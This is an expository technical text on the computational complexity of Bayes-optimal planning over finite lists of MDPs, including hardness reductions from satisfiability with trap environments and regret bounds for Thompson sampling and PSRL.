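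In the duplicate-card game, the agent has to name the one card that appears twice in a 53-card deck. That card comes up with probability 2/53 and every other card with probability 1/53, so no draw rules out any hypothesis. Each time a card appears, the hypothesis that it is the duplicate doubles in weight relative to the others. The posterior depends on 52 counts, which can grow without limit. The agent can make its chance of winning as close to 1 as it likes, but never exactly 1, by drawing for long enough and then naming the most frequent card.

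*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) uses a smaller version with three cards, where either card 1 or card 2 appears twice. If the agent initially assigns probability 3/4 to card 2 being the duplicate, drawing card 2 raises this to 6/7 and drawing card 1 lowers it to 3/5. Guessing that the card drawn more often is the duplicate is right 67% of the time after one draw, 74% after three and 88% after eleven.

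The agent can also need unlimited memory because the evidence it sees is random. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) describes a game in which the agent collects random evidence about which of two environments it is in until, at a random moment, it has to guess. If the prior gives both environments equal weight, the best policy is to guess the one under which the whole history was more probable. No policy with a fixed amount of memory does equally well, because evidence for one environment can build up for any length of time before it shifts back toward the other. The best policy is still easy to compute, since the agent only needs to count what it has seen.

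### One environment for each clause

Computation becomes hard when the list has many environments and they involve chance. In the earlier POMDP built from a logical formula, the agent and a series of coin flips set the variables, and the agent didn't know which clause had to come out true. The game also kept a hidden record of whether that clause was true yet, so it wasn't a list of MDPs. We can remove the record by giving each clause its own environment, with equal prior weights, and ending the game with a reward of 1 as soon as that environment's clause becomes true. If the variables run out first, the reward is 0.

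The state only needs to include which variable comes next, the latest coin flip, and whether the agent has won or lost, so each environment is an ordinary, fully observed MDP. While the game continues, the agent can infer that the selected clause isn't true yet, but this doesn't help it, because its choices only matter while that clause isn't true.

As before, the best expected reward is 1 if the formula is true and below 1 if it is false. Computing the Bayes-optimal value for a finite list of MDPs is therefore PSPACE-hard.

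This is the separate proof that the Bayesian case needed. The result isn't new. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, credit Steimle and colleagues with showing that exact planning for a known list of environments is PSPACE-hard. Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, report that maximising expected reward over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, as it is for general POMDPs.

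This proof depends on the coin flips. Without them, all the environments would be deterministic, and winning the game would only require choosing values that make every clause true. Deciding whether such values exist is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. The coin flips make the problem harder by creating exponentially many histories, so a policy may no longer have a short description.

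Bovy and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-hard for the worst-environment score even when all the environments have identical dynamics and differ only in the state labels the agent sees.

### Fixed and growing lists

Most research on multiple-environment MDPs is about how likely the agent is to achieve a goal, such as reaching a target state. Raskin and Sankur give the example of a medical treatment that has to work for two groups of patients whom doctors can't tell apart. A policy's score is its probability of success in the worst environment, so there is no prior. The table shows the complexity when the goal is to reach a target, with general POMDPs for comparison.

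| Question | Fixed K, at least 2 | Growing K | General POMDPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent succeed with probability exactly 1? | Polynomial | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it get as close to 1 as it likes? | Polynomial | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| What is its best probability, to a given precision? | NP-hard | NP-hard | Undecidable |

EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Raskin and Sankur proved the results for two environments. For longer lists, Suilen and colleagues, building on earlier work, settled the question about probability exactly 1, and Chatterjee and colleagues settled the one about getting arbitrarily close to 1. Most of these results also hold for parity objectives, a broad family of goals that depend on which states the agent visits infinitely often.

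With fixed K, the first question is easy for much the same reason as in deterministic environments. Succeeding with probability 1 depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, so an algorithm only has to track which environments the agent has not ruled out. Suilen and colleagues stress that this set can only shrink, and they show that a winning policy needs memory exponential only in the number of environments.

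Getting arbitrarily close to 1 is more complicated, since an agent in something like the duplicate-card game can identify the environment with a tiny chance of error but never rule out the alternatives. Chatterjee and colleagues show that this too takes only polynomial time when K is fixed.

### From the worst environment to the prior average

A Bayes-optimal agent maximises its average score under the prior, so these results don't automatically apply to it. But Bordais and Raskin point out that a value of 1 is achievable under one score exactly when it is achievable under the other.

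Suppose every environment on the list has positive weight, and let d be the smallest weight. If a policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε in every environment, then its weighted average success probability is at least 1 − ε. Conversely, if the average is at least 1 − dε, then the policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε in every environment. This is because each environment lowers the average by its weight times its probability of failure. If that probability were above ε in any environment, the average would fall below 1 − dε. For example, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, an average of 0.99 guarantees a success probability of at least 0.9 in the less likely environment.

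The average can therefore get arbitrarily close to 1 exactly when a single policy can get arbitrarily close to 1 in every environment at once. In the Heaven-and-Hell problem, each environment has a good policy of its own, but no single first move works in both, so the average can't approach 1. Deciding whether the prior average can get arbitrarily close to 1 is thus also PSPACE-complete, but it takes polynomial time when K is fixed.

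The best average score and the best worst-case score can differ when they are below 1. In the Heaven-and-Hell problem with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the Bayes-optimal policy averages 0.6 but scores 0 in the worst environment. Choosing the first move by a fair coin toss scores 0.5 in both environments, the best possible worst-case score.

Randomising can therefore improve the worst case, and Brice and colleagues show that for a finite horizon the agent never has to mix more than K deterministic policies. Randomising can't improve the prior average, because a mixture never has a higher average than the best policy in it.

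Bordais and Raskin also prove, more generally, that the best worst-case score equals the lowest Bayes-optimal value over all priors on the same list. In the Heaven-and-Hell problem, the prior with the lowest value gives each environment a weight of 0.5. The Bayes-optimal value under that prior is 0.5, the same score that the coin toss achieves.

The NP-hardness of computing the worst-case score for two environments carries over to approximating the Bayes-optimal value. With two environments, the prior is a single number x, the weight of the first one. Each policy's average score is a straight line in x. The Bayes-optimal value is the highest of these lines at each x, so it is a convex curve, and its minimum is the worst-case score. We can find the minimum by repeatedly comparing the values at two interior points and discarding the part of the interval that can't contain it. The number of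 comparisons grows only with the number of digits of precision required. A fast algorithm for approximating the Bayes-optimal value would therefore give a fast algorithm for the worst-case score, which is impossible unless P = NP.

### How much precision makes it hard?

This hardness result covers only algorithms that must compute as many digits as the user asks for. A rough answer is much easier to compute when the list is short. Shifting prior weight δ from some hypotheses to others changes the Bayes-optimal value by at most δ, since every policy's value lies between 0 and 1 under each hypothesis. The grid method mentioned earlier therefore loses only a little accuracy each time it rounds the posterior.

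Kwon and colleagues report that the running time of point-based value iteration, a standard method of this kind, grows polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps and with the precision of the grid, but exponentially with the number of environments, K. With two environments and a polynomial number of steps, the problem can therefore be hard only if the solution must be extremely precise.

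The exponential dependence on K soon becomes a serious limitation. A grid that rounds weights to the nearest 0.001 has 1,001 points for two hypotheses, 501,501 for three and about 42 billion for five.

Bordais and Raskin have a different algorithm for infinite-horizon goals, which relies on the true environment never changing. The agent learns only from actions whose outcome probabilities differ across the remaining environments, so between those actions it can plan as in a known MDP. After enough such actions, at least one environment's weight is very likely to be close to zero. The algorithm then drops that environment, which loses a little accuracy, and repeats the process until only one is left.

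If the environments barely differ, the agent may need a huge number of informative actions to tell them apart, just as it takes an enormous number of flips to tell a fair coin from one with a bias of one in a billion. As a result, the algorithm's memory use depends on how the probabilities in the input are written. It is polynomial if they are written in unary, where 1/1,000 takes about a thousand symbols, and exponential if they are written in ordinary digits. For general POMDPs, no algorithm can solve the corresponding approximation problem.

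### When the agent has to learn the list

So far, the agent has known the transition probabilities and rewards of every MDP on the list. Kwon and colleagues study an agent that has to learn them from experience. At the start of each episode, one of K MDPs is drawn at random, and the agent acts in it for a fixed number of steps without knowing which one it is. The goal is to find a policy with a high average reward over these draws.

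They prove that in the worst case this takes on the order of

(SA/K)ᴷ / ε²

episodes, where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the optimal average reward. With 20 states, 5 actions and 5 environments, the first factor is 20⁵, or 3.2 million. With 10 environments, it is 10 billion. The limit is on the amount of data, so faster computers wouldn't help.

The hard example works like a combination lock. Transitions are deterministic, and only one sequence of K actions in one particular environment leads to the large reward. After any wrong sequence, the agent can't tell which part of it was wrong. The agent also can't count on staying in one environment long enough to understand it, because the next episode may use a different one.

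The difficulty disappears if someone tells the agent after each episode which environment it was in. Kwon and colleagues' algorithm then keeps separate statistics for each environment and needs only a polynomial number of episodes. It still has to plan for its estimated list of environments in every episode, so the guarantee assumes a good enough planner.

An agent can identify its environment within a fairly short episode, without being told, if every action in every state has noticeably different outcome probabilities in different environments and the agent starts with reasonable estimates. Kwon and colleagues tested this on random problems with 7 environments, 15 states and 3 actions. The agent did as well as one that was told the true environment after each episode when its initial estimates were good, but it could get stuck with a suboptimal policy when they were poor.

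*RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) presents the first sample-efficient algorithm that needs no such assumptions. The algorithm is designed to use a number of episodes polynomial in S and A raised to the power K, which would match the lower bound up to polynomial factors. When episodes are long and K is small, this is a big improvement on trying action sequences, whose number grows exponentially with episode length.

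In practice, people often estimate the list from earlier data, so it contains errors. Brunskill derived a bound on how much these errors can change the value of an action, but acknowledged that the bound is not very informative in the worst case. In preliminary tests on a machine-maintenance problem, planning with a slightly wrong list worked at least as well as the bonus method.

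## How close to Bayes-optimal can a fast algorithm get when mistakes are irreversible?

A patient online shop can get close to the optimum by trying its products in any order, because a bad suggestion wastes only one round. The same approach can be disastrous when some mistakes are permanent.

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked whether a fast algorithm could get close to the Bayes-optimal value in such cases. In her question, the prior is an explicit list of K small MDPs, some of which contain traps. The algorithm must be weakly feasible (polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses), and its value must approach the Bayes-optimal value as γ tends to 1. The question arose in a discussion of whether to define intelligence by vanishing regret or by Bayes-optimality. Traps can make vanishing regret impossible, but Bayes-optimality isn't much use as a standard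 if no feasible agent can come near it.

The hardness results Kosoy knew of ruled out only exact optimality, and only in stochastic environments. She wrote that neither answer would surprise her much, and later recorded one that largely settles the question. The problem is NP-hard even if every environment is deterministic, and unless P = NP, any polynomial-time algorithm sometimes has an error of at least order 1/K.

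The derivation below arrives at the same bound. It is not a published theorem, but a reader can check each step by hand.

### From clauses to traps

The derivation reuses the earlier construction, which gives each clause of a formula its own environment, but removes the coin flips so that the agent sets every variable. The underlying problem is then satisfiability, which means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Lusena and colleagues used a similar game in which a clause is chosen secretly at random and the agent sets the variables one by one without observing anything.

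Suppose the formula has n variables and m clauses. The prior then has K = m hypotheses, each with weight 1/m. They share the same states and actions, and they all work like this:

1. The agent goes through the variables in order and sets each one to true or false.
2. The state shows which variable comes next and whether the environment's own clause is true yet.
3. There is no reward until the agent has set the last variable.
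4. If the clause is true by then, the agent goes to Heaven, which pays 1 in every round forever. Otherwise it goes to Hell, which pays 0 forever.

Each environment has 2n + 1 states, two actions, and no random transitions. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes 400 environments with 201 states each, which a computer can write out almost instantly.

As before, it doesn't help the agent to see whether its clause is true yet, because its choices stop mattering once the clause is true. Until then, it sees the same thing in every environment, so a deterministic policy makes the same choices in all of them. These choices form a single assignment, and the agent reaches Heaven in exactly those environments whose clauses the assignment makes true. Bovy and colleagues use a similar argument for agents that see the state only intermittently. Such an agent might never see the state, and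 in that case it follows a fixed sequence of actions, which encodes an assignment.

A policy's value is therefore γⁿ, the discount for the n rounds without reward, times the fraction of clauses its assignment makes true. As γ tends to 1, the Bayes-optimal value tends to the largest fraction of clauses any assignment can make true.

### Four clauses that can't all be true

The smallest interesting example has two variables and four clauses. Every assignment makes exactly one of the clauses false.

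| x₁ | x₂ | False clause |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | not x₁ or not x₂ |
| true | false | not x₁ or x₂ |
| false | true | x₁ or not x₂ |
| false | false | x₁ or x₂ |

An agent that knows which clause it faces can always make it true, so each environment has an optimal value of γ², or 0.980 for γ = 0.99. An agent that starts with a weight of 1/4 on each clause can get at most 3/4 of this, or 0.735.

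Suppose the agent sets x₁ to true. With probability 1/2, it sees that its clause is now true, and it will go to Heaven. Otherwise, the clause is either "not x₁ or x₂", which requires x₂ to be true, or "not x₁ or not x₂", which requires x₂ to be false, with equal probability. The agent has narrowed its environment down to two possibilities, but it has only the choice of x₂ left, and either value leads to Hell in one of them. It therefore ends up in Hell with probability 1/4 overall.

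### How small an error is hard to achieve

If a formula is satisfiable, the Bayes-optimal value is γⁿ. If it isn't, every assignment leaves at least one of the m clauses false, so the value is at most (1 − 1/m)γⁿ. Setting γ to 1 − 1/(4mn) makes γⁿ at least 1 − 1/(4m). The two cases then differ by at least 3/(4m), so an algorithm that always estimates the Bayes-optimal value to within 1/(3m) can be used to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. Since m = K, computing the value with an error below 1/(3K) is NP-hard.

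This remains true even if the algorithm's running time can also grow polynomially with 1/(1 − γ), the agent's effective horizon, because that horizon is only 4mn steps here.

It doesn't help to skip the estimate and just choose good actions. We could run such an agent on a computer, keep telling it that its clause isn't true yet, and write down its choices. If the formula is satisfiable and the agent's value is within 1/(2m) of the optimum, the choices must satisfy every clause, so the agent has solved the satisfiability problem. (For agents that toss coins, the argument needs the slightly stronger assumption that randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems quickly either.)

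Short lists are unaffected, because the earlier algorithm for deterministic environments works with or without traps, and its running time is exponential only in K.

### Is there a safe way to learn?

A designer might want to know whether the prior is learnable before switching an agent on. In the construction above, the prior is learnable exactly when the formula is satisfiable. An agent that knows its clause always reaches Heaven, so as γ tends to 1, the lowest possible Bayesian regret tends to the smallest fraction of clauses that an assignment can leave false. This fraction is zero if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1/m if it isn't.

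Deciding whether a finite-list prior is learnable is therefore NP-hard, as Kosoy has also stated. For deterministic environments, the problem is also in NP, because a small policy tree can prove that a prior is learnable. To check the proof, we follow the tree under each hypothesis until the agent's path repeats, then compare the agent's average reward per step in the loop with the best average it could have reached from the start. When the environments involve chance, the problem is PSPACE-hard, by the coin-flip construction from the previous section. Some restricted kinds of prior have fast tests for learnability.

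### Larger errors

With K = 1,000 hypotheses, an error of 1/K is a loss of only 0.001. A stronger theorem about satisfiability shows that much larger losses are unavoidable.

Suppose each clause contains exactly three different variables. Only one of the eight ways to set these variables makes the clause false, so an agent that sets every variable by tossing a coin reaches Heaven with probability 7/8. Håstad, in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001), proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a noticeably better fraction of the optimum unless P = NP. *Approximating Satisfiable Satisfiability Problems* notes that this holds even for satisfiable formulas. When the formula is satisfiable, the Bayes-optimal agent is certain to reach Heaven, but for any fixed ε > 0, no fast agent can reach it with probability at least 7/8 + ε for every such formula unless P = NP. This gap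 doesn't shrink as γ tends to 1.

Håstad's result builds on probabilistically checkable proofs, which a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen symbols. Every correct "yes" answer to an NP problem has such a proof, while any attempted proof of a false "yes" fails a fixed fraction of the possible checks. If we turn the symbols into variables and the checks into clauses, a false "yes" becomes a formula in which every assignment leaves a fixed fraction of the clauses false. The first explicit limit derived this way, in 1993, ruled out only guarantees above 93/94 (about 99%) of the optimum and needed a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Håstad designed checks that lowered the limit to 7/8, which is exactly what coin tossing achieves.

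### Chaining copies of the game

We can make the loss even larger by requiring the agent to win t rounds of the variable-setting game in a row, each with its own hidden clause. A failure in any round sends it to Hell, and it reaches Heaven only after winning them all. Each hypothesis now specifies a sequence of t clauses, so there are mᵗ equally weighted hypotheses.

If the formula is satisfiable, the agent can reach Heaven with certainty by using the same satisfying assignment every round. If no assignment satisfies more than about 7/8 of the clauses, the agent wins each round with probability at most about 7/8. The clauses are independent, so earlier rounds don't help it predict the next one. Its chance of reaching Heaven is then at most about 26% with 10 rounds and 7% with 20, and it is less than 1% with 35.

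For any fixed t, the list's length is polynomial in the size of the formula, so a fast algorithm for the chained game would still give a fast way to tell the two kinds of formula apart. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 1% of the Bayes-optimal value, or any other fixed percentage above zero. But the lists in this proof are very long, with 10⁷⁰ hypotheses for 100 clauses and 35 rounds. The result limits what an algorithm can guarantee for every list, and it doesn't predict that agents will do this badly on lists that people actually use.

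Lusena and colleagues chained m² copies of their own game, which makes the chance of success tiny even if each assignment leaves only one clause false. Their process can draw a new hidden clause at the start of each copy. But each MDP in a list has to fix the whole sequence of hidden clauses in advance, so m² copies would need m^(m²) MDPs, or 10¹⁰⁰ for a formula with ten clauses. The argument for lists therefore uses a fixed number of copies and relies on Håstad's theorem to show that each one is hard enough.

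### What a fast algorithm can guarantee

A simple algorithm always achieves at least 1/K of the Bayes-optimal value. It finds the optimal policy for each hypothesis separately, which means solving K ordinary MDPs. Let Vᵢ* be the value of hypothesis i's optimal policy when that hypothesis is true. The algorithm picks the hypothesis with the largest wᵢVᵢ* and follows its policy forever.

Since values can't be negative, this policy earns at least wᵢVᵢ* on average. The Bayes-optimal value is at most w₁V₁* + … + w_K V_K*, because no policy can beat the optimal one in any environment. This sum has K terms, so it is at most K times its largest term. The chosen policy therefore earns at least 1/K of the Bayes-optimal value.

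Sometimes the algorithm does far better than its guarantee. In the four-clause game, it achieves the Bayes-optimal 3/4, and the guarantee is only a quarter of that. In other cases, it does no better than the guarantee. Suppose one of 100 doors leads to Heaven, with each door equally likely, and the rest lead to Hell. A notice shows the right door, but reading it takes a round and gives no reward. An agent that is already sure which door is right has no reason to read the notice, so none of the 100 policies reads it, and the algorithm reaches Heaven with probability 1/100. A Bayes-optimal agent with γ close to 1 reads the notice and always reaches Heaven.

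A cleverer algorithm would take the notice into account, but it couldn't guarantee much better than 1/K for every prior. This follows from a different construction, again a derivation rather than a published theorem, based on a graph with K points, some of which are joined by lines. Each point is a hypothesis with weight 1/K. The agent goes through the lines one at a time and, for each line, has to discard one of the two points it joins. If the agent discards the point representing the true environment, it goes to Hell. If that point survives to the end, the agent goes to Heaven.

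An agent that knows the true point can avoid discarding it. Without that knowledge, it can't save two points joined by a line, so the points it saves form an independent set, which is a set with no lines between its members. It can save any independent set, so as γ tends to 1, the Bayes-optimal value tends to the size of the largest independent set divided by K. With five points in a ring, for example, the largest independent set has two points, so the value tends to 2/5.

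If we swap the joined and unjoined pairs in a graph, its independent sets become cliques, in which every pair of points is joined, so large independent sets are as hard to find as large cliques. *Linear Degree Extractors and the Inapproximability of Max Clique and Chromatic Number* (2007) proves that approximating the size of the largest clique to within a factor of K^(1−ε) is NP-hard for every ε above zero. Unless P = NP, a fast algorithm therefore can't guarantee 1/K^0.99 of the Bayes-optimal value for all K, while the simple algorithm guarantees 1/K.

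The graph construction gives a much stronger limit than the chained clauses do, but it produces only unlearnable priors, because each line forces the agent to give up a point. We still need the chained clauses to show that fast agents can fail badly when the prior is learnable and a safe policy exists.

### What would count as a good approximation?

Kosoy later set out two requirements for an approximation algorithm that can deal with traps. First, it should have a lower bound on its expected reward compared with the Bayes-optimal policy, and this bound should be fairly close to an upper bound on what any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve. Second, it should approach the Bayes-optimal value with close to the lowest possible regret when there are no traps, and lose proportionally little when there are only small ones. She wrote that she could only speculate about how to meet these requirements.

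If the bounds can depend only on K, the simple algorithm and the graph construction come close to meeting her first requirement. But a guarantee of 1/K is useless for a long list. A useful bound would have to depend on another property of the prior, such as how much the agent can learn before it has to take a risk.

The simple algorithm also fails the second requirement. Suppose one slot machine always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The algorithm picks one and plays it forever, so its expected payoff is 0.5 per play, even though a single payoff of 0 is enough to show that it should switch.

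We could patch this by checking the list for traps, which is easy because every environment is written out in full, and running PSRL if there are none. But adding one negligible trap to one unlikely hypothesis would then switch the agent back to the simple algorithm and could halve its reward. Kosoy's condition on small traps rules out this kind of jump, and it is reasonable because a mild trap can't do much damage. If the reward in Hell is 0.9 per round instead of 0 in the four-clause game, the limit of the Bayes-optimal value as γ tends to 1 rises from 0.75 to 0.975, and even an agent that ends up in Hell gets close to 0.9.

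### Adding a way back

All the formula games become easy to play well if the agent can leave Hell and return to the first variable in one round, with the hidden clause unchanged. In the four-clause game, the agent can start by setting both variables to true. If it fails, the clause must be "not x₁ or not x₂", so it returns and sets both to false. This strategy's value is 0.75γ² + 0.25γ⁵, which is 0.973 for γ = 0.99, compared with 0.980 for an agent that knew the clause from the start. Both values approach 1 as γ approaches 1.

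The same approach works for any formula. The agent picks a clause that it hasn't ruled out, follows the policy for that clause, and either reaches Heaven or rules the clause out. It can fail at most K − 1 times, and each failure takes n + 1 rounds. With three variables per clause, even an agent that chooses its actions by tossing coins reaches Heaven in 8/7 attempts on average, however many clauses there are. For 100 variables and γ = 0.9999, its value is 0.989, and no policy can do better than 0.990.

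Computing the exact optimum is still NP-hard with the door, because the agent can be certain of succeeding at the first attempt only if the formula is satisfiable. But the agent now loses very little reward if its first attempt fails.

The loss from a reversible mistake depends on how long the agent takes to recover. If getting through the door in the four-clause game takes 1,000 rounds, an agent with γ = 0.99 gets a value of 0.735, the same to three decimal places as if there were no door. With γ = 0.99999, the delay lowers the agent's value by only about 0.0025.

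## How well does Thompson sampling do when every mistake can be undone?

In the formula games with a way back, an agent gets close to the optimum just by trying one hypothesis after another. Thompson sampling does something similar in any environment where mistakes are reversible, and researchers have proved upper bounds on how much reward it loses.

These bounds also limit how far Thompson sampling can fall short of the Bayes-optimal policy, because that policy's regret can't be below zero. If Thompson sampling has a Bayesian regret of 0.02, its value is within 0.02 of the Bayes-optimal value, even if nobody can compute that value.

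### One draw and one plan per episode

PSRL, the version of Thompson sampling for MDPs, draws one hypothesis at the start of each episode of τ steps, follows the optimal policy for that hypothesis until the episode ends, and then updates the posterior. In the basic setting, the environment returns to a starting state after each episode.

Most of the computation usually goes into finding the optimal policy. Finding it by working backwards from the end of the episode takes about τS²A operations, which is 200 million for 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, or less than a second on a laptop. For a list of K hypotheses, updating the posterior takes about τK multiplications, or 20,000 for K = 1,000. Doubling K doubles the number of multiplications. By contrast, the exact algorithm for deterministic environments has to solve an MDP for each set of hypotheses, and doubling K roughly squares the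 number of sets.

Many other learning algorithms are optimistic, meaning they plan for the most favourable environment that is still plausible given the data. Finding that environment can be difficult because the algorithm has to search a whole family of MDPs, whereas PSRL plans for only one.

### Why a single draw is enough

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved the first regret bound for PSRL. Their proof starts from the fact that, at the start of each episode, the true MDP and the sampled MDP have the same distribution given the history so far. This is because the agent draws its sample from the posterior, which also gives its probabilities for the true MDP.

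Let M be the true MDP and M′ the sampled one, with optimal policies π and π′. Write V(π, M) for the expected reward of policy π in M over one episode. The agent follows π′, so its regret in that episode is V(π, M) − V(π′, M). We can split this into two parts:

{V(π, M) − V(π′, M′)} + {V(π′, M′) − V(π′, M)}

The first part is the best possible reward in the true MDP minus the best possible reward in the sampled one. Since the two MDPs have the same distribution, this difference is zero on average. The second part is what the agent expects its policy to earn minus what the policy actually earns. The agent's expected regret therefore equals its average error in predicting the reward of its own policy.

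We can check this in the earlier example, where option A gives a reward of 0.5 and option B gives 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. In an episode of one round, the agent draws "B is good" with probability 0.4, plays B and predicts a reward of 1. B's average reward is only 0.4, so the prediction is too high by 0.6. With probability 0.6, the agent plays A and correctly predicts 0.5. The average error is therefore 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The regret is also 0.24, because an agent that knew B's reward would average 0.7 and this one averages 0.46.

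This is useful because the agent gets data about the predictions that affect its regret. If its prediction is wrong, the sampled MDP must be wrong about some state-action pair that the policy visits, and each visit provides evidence about that pair. Errors about pairs the agent never visits don't affect its regret.

After n visits to a state-action pair, the typical error in an estimate is about 1/√n. Over n visits, these errors add up to at most 2√n. The total over all SA pairs is largest when the agent divides its T steps evenly among them, which gives 2√(SAT). An error in a single transition can affect the reward for the rest of the episode, so the bound also includes a factor of τ. Osband and colleagues' proof has another factor of √S, because the agent has to estimate the probabilities of S possible next states.

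### Regret bounds for repeated episodes

The result is that PSRL's expected total regret over T steps is at most of order

τS√(AT log(SAT))

when each reward is between 0 and 1. The bound holds for any prior, but it assumes that the environment really is drawn from that prior. The total regret keeps growing, but the average regret per step tends to zero. Ignoring the logarithm, the agent has to run four times as long to halve its average regret. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, reduced the factor of S to √S, up to logarithms.

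The bounds are very loose for small problems. RiverSwim is a standard test with six states in a row. Swimming left with the current always works and leads to a small reward, while swimming right often fails but leads to a much larger one. No agent can lose more than 1 per step, so a bound is informative only if it is below T. For episodes of 20 steps, the 2013 bound, with the constant from its proof, is larger than T until T reaches about 16.5 million.

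PSRL did far better than this in Osband and colleagues' simulations. Over 10,000 steps of RiverSwim, it lost a total of about 69, compared with 1,260 for UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with a similar regret bound. PSRL also lost less in randomly generated MDPs. Part of the difference arises because UCRL2 allows for the worst plausible error in every state-action pair at once, which makes it explore far more than necessary.

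Regret can also be low on average under the prior but high in an unlikely environment. For example, a Bayesian regret of 100 allows a regret of 10,000 in an environment with prior weight 0.01. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes this limitation and lists variants of PSRL that add some optimism and have tight worst-case bounds.

### Learning without resets

Many environments never return to a starting state. The agent can still divide time into episodes, but it has to decide how long they should be. If they are too short, it may never carry out a plan whose reward comes late. If their length is fixed, it may lose some reward at every change of policy, and these losses average a constant amount per step. Algorithms for this setting therefore make episodes longer over time. A common rule is to start a new episode when the number of visits to some state-action pair has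 doubled.

With this rule, the length of an episode depends on what happens during it, so the proof above no longer works. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, found this mistake in an earlier proof by other researchers and gave a counterexample. The counterexample has one state and one action, and the reward is either always 1 or always 0, with equal probability. An episode ends as soon as the agent receives a reward of 1, or after 1,000 steps.

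If the agent wrongly draws the hypothesis with reward 0, it finds out after one step, but if it wrongly draws the one with reward 1, it keeps its mistaken belief for 1,000 steps. Each mistake has probability 1/4, but the overestimates last longer, so the two no longer cancel out. Over 1,000 steps, the agent expects about 250 more reward than it gets. The example shows that the proof was wrong. It doesn't show that the algorithm performs badly, because the agent has only one action and so loses no reward by being mistaken.

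*Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (2017) solves the problem by adding a second rule that limits each episode to at most one step longer than the previous one. The agent knows this maximum length before it draws a hypothesis, so the proof can use the maximum in place of the random length. The algorithm's expected regret is of order HS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, where H bounds how much more total reward the agent can expect from the best starting state than from the worst.

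This bound requires the MDP to be weakly communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy, except for states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. The Heaven-and-Hell problem doesn't meet this condition.

### Regret as the price of information

The bounds so far depend on the numbers of states and actions, but not on how much the agent already knows. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, derived a bound for bandits that does. It uses entropy to measure how uncertain the agent is about which action is best. The entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the actions, where p is the probability the agent gives to that action being the best one. It is zero when the agent is certain, and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 when four actions are equally likely to be best.

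Each round, the agent expects to lose some reward and to gain some information, where the information gain is the expected fall in entropy. Russo and Van Roy define the information ratio as

(expected regret in this round)² / (expected information gain in this round)

If this ratio is never above C, the regret in a round is at most √(C × information gain). The total information gain can't exceed the initial entropy H, because entropy can't fall below zero. The sum of these bounds is largest when the agent gains information at an even rate, H/T per round, so the total regret over T rounds is at most √(CHT).

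Russo and Van Roy prove that, for Thompson sampling, C is at most half the number of actions. The agent's expected regret can be large only if learning that an action is best would greatly change the reward the agent expects from that action. In that case, the action's reward is good evidence about whether it is best. Thompson sampling gets this evidence because it chooses each action with the probability that the action is best.

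With 4 actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most √(½ × 4 × 1.39 × 10,000) ≈ 167, or less than 2% of the maximum possible reward. If the agent starts out 97% sure which action is best and gives the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 and the bound falls to 58.

The bound also improves when trying one action gives information about others. In a linear bandit, each action has d known features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Russo and Van Roy show that d can then replace the number of actions in the bound. With 1,000 actions that are equally likely to be best and 10,000 rounds, having five features reduces the bound from about 5,880 to 416.

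In *Entropic Regret I*, Kosoy applied the same idea to deterministic MDPs without resets, assuming that there are no traps. Her bound on Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret depends on the entropy of the prior, how much reward the agent loses by starting from a bad state, and the "prediction dimension" of the list of hypotheses. The prediction dimension is the length of the longest sequence of experiments in which the earlier results never determine the next one.

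The prediction dimension is at most SA, but it can be far smaller. Suppose the environment is a ring of 100 cells, each on or off, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ states. If each cell's next state depends only on the cell itself, its two neighbours and which of four actions the agent takes, and rewards follow a similar local rule, the prediction dimension is at most 40. An agent can therefore learn the rules from relatively few observations. Planning is still hard, because PSRL has to find the optimal policy for an MDP with 2¹⁰⁰ states.

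*Dimensional regret without resets*, Kosoy's follow-up, notes that her first bound is weaker without resets. A rough calculation shows why. With episodes of L steps, changing policies adds regret proportional to 1/L per step, while the regret from bad draws grows like √(L(1 − γ)). The sum of the two is smallest when L is proportional to (1 − γ)^(−1/3), and the regret is then proportional to the cube root of 1 − γ. With resets, changing policies adds no regret, and the total is proportional to the square root of 1 − γ. If 1 − γ becomes 1,000 times smaller, the regret falls by a factor of 10 without resets and about 32 with them.

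### Recoverable environments

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied a much larger class of problems. Their environments can depend on the whole history and can be only partly visible to the agent. There can be infinitely many hypotheses, as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The prior must give the true environment a positive weight.

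The agent follows each sampled policy for one effective horizon, which is long enough to include all but a small fraction of the total discounted reward. The fraction shrinks towards zero over time.

Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that in every environment on the list, the expected difference between the optimal value and the agent's value tends to zero. Both values are measured from the agent's current position, so they ignore any reward it has already lost.

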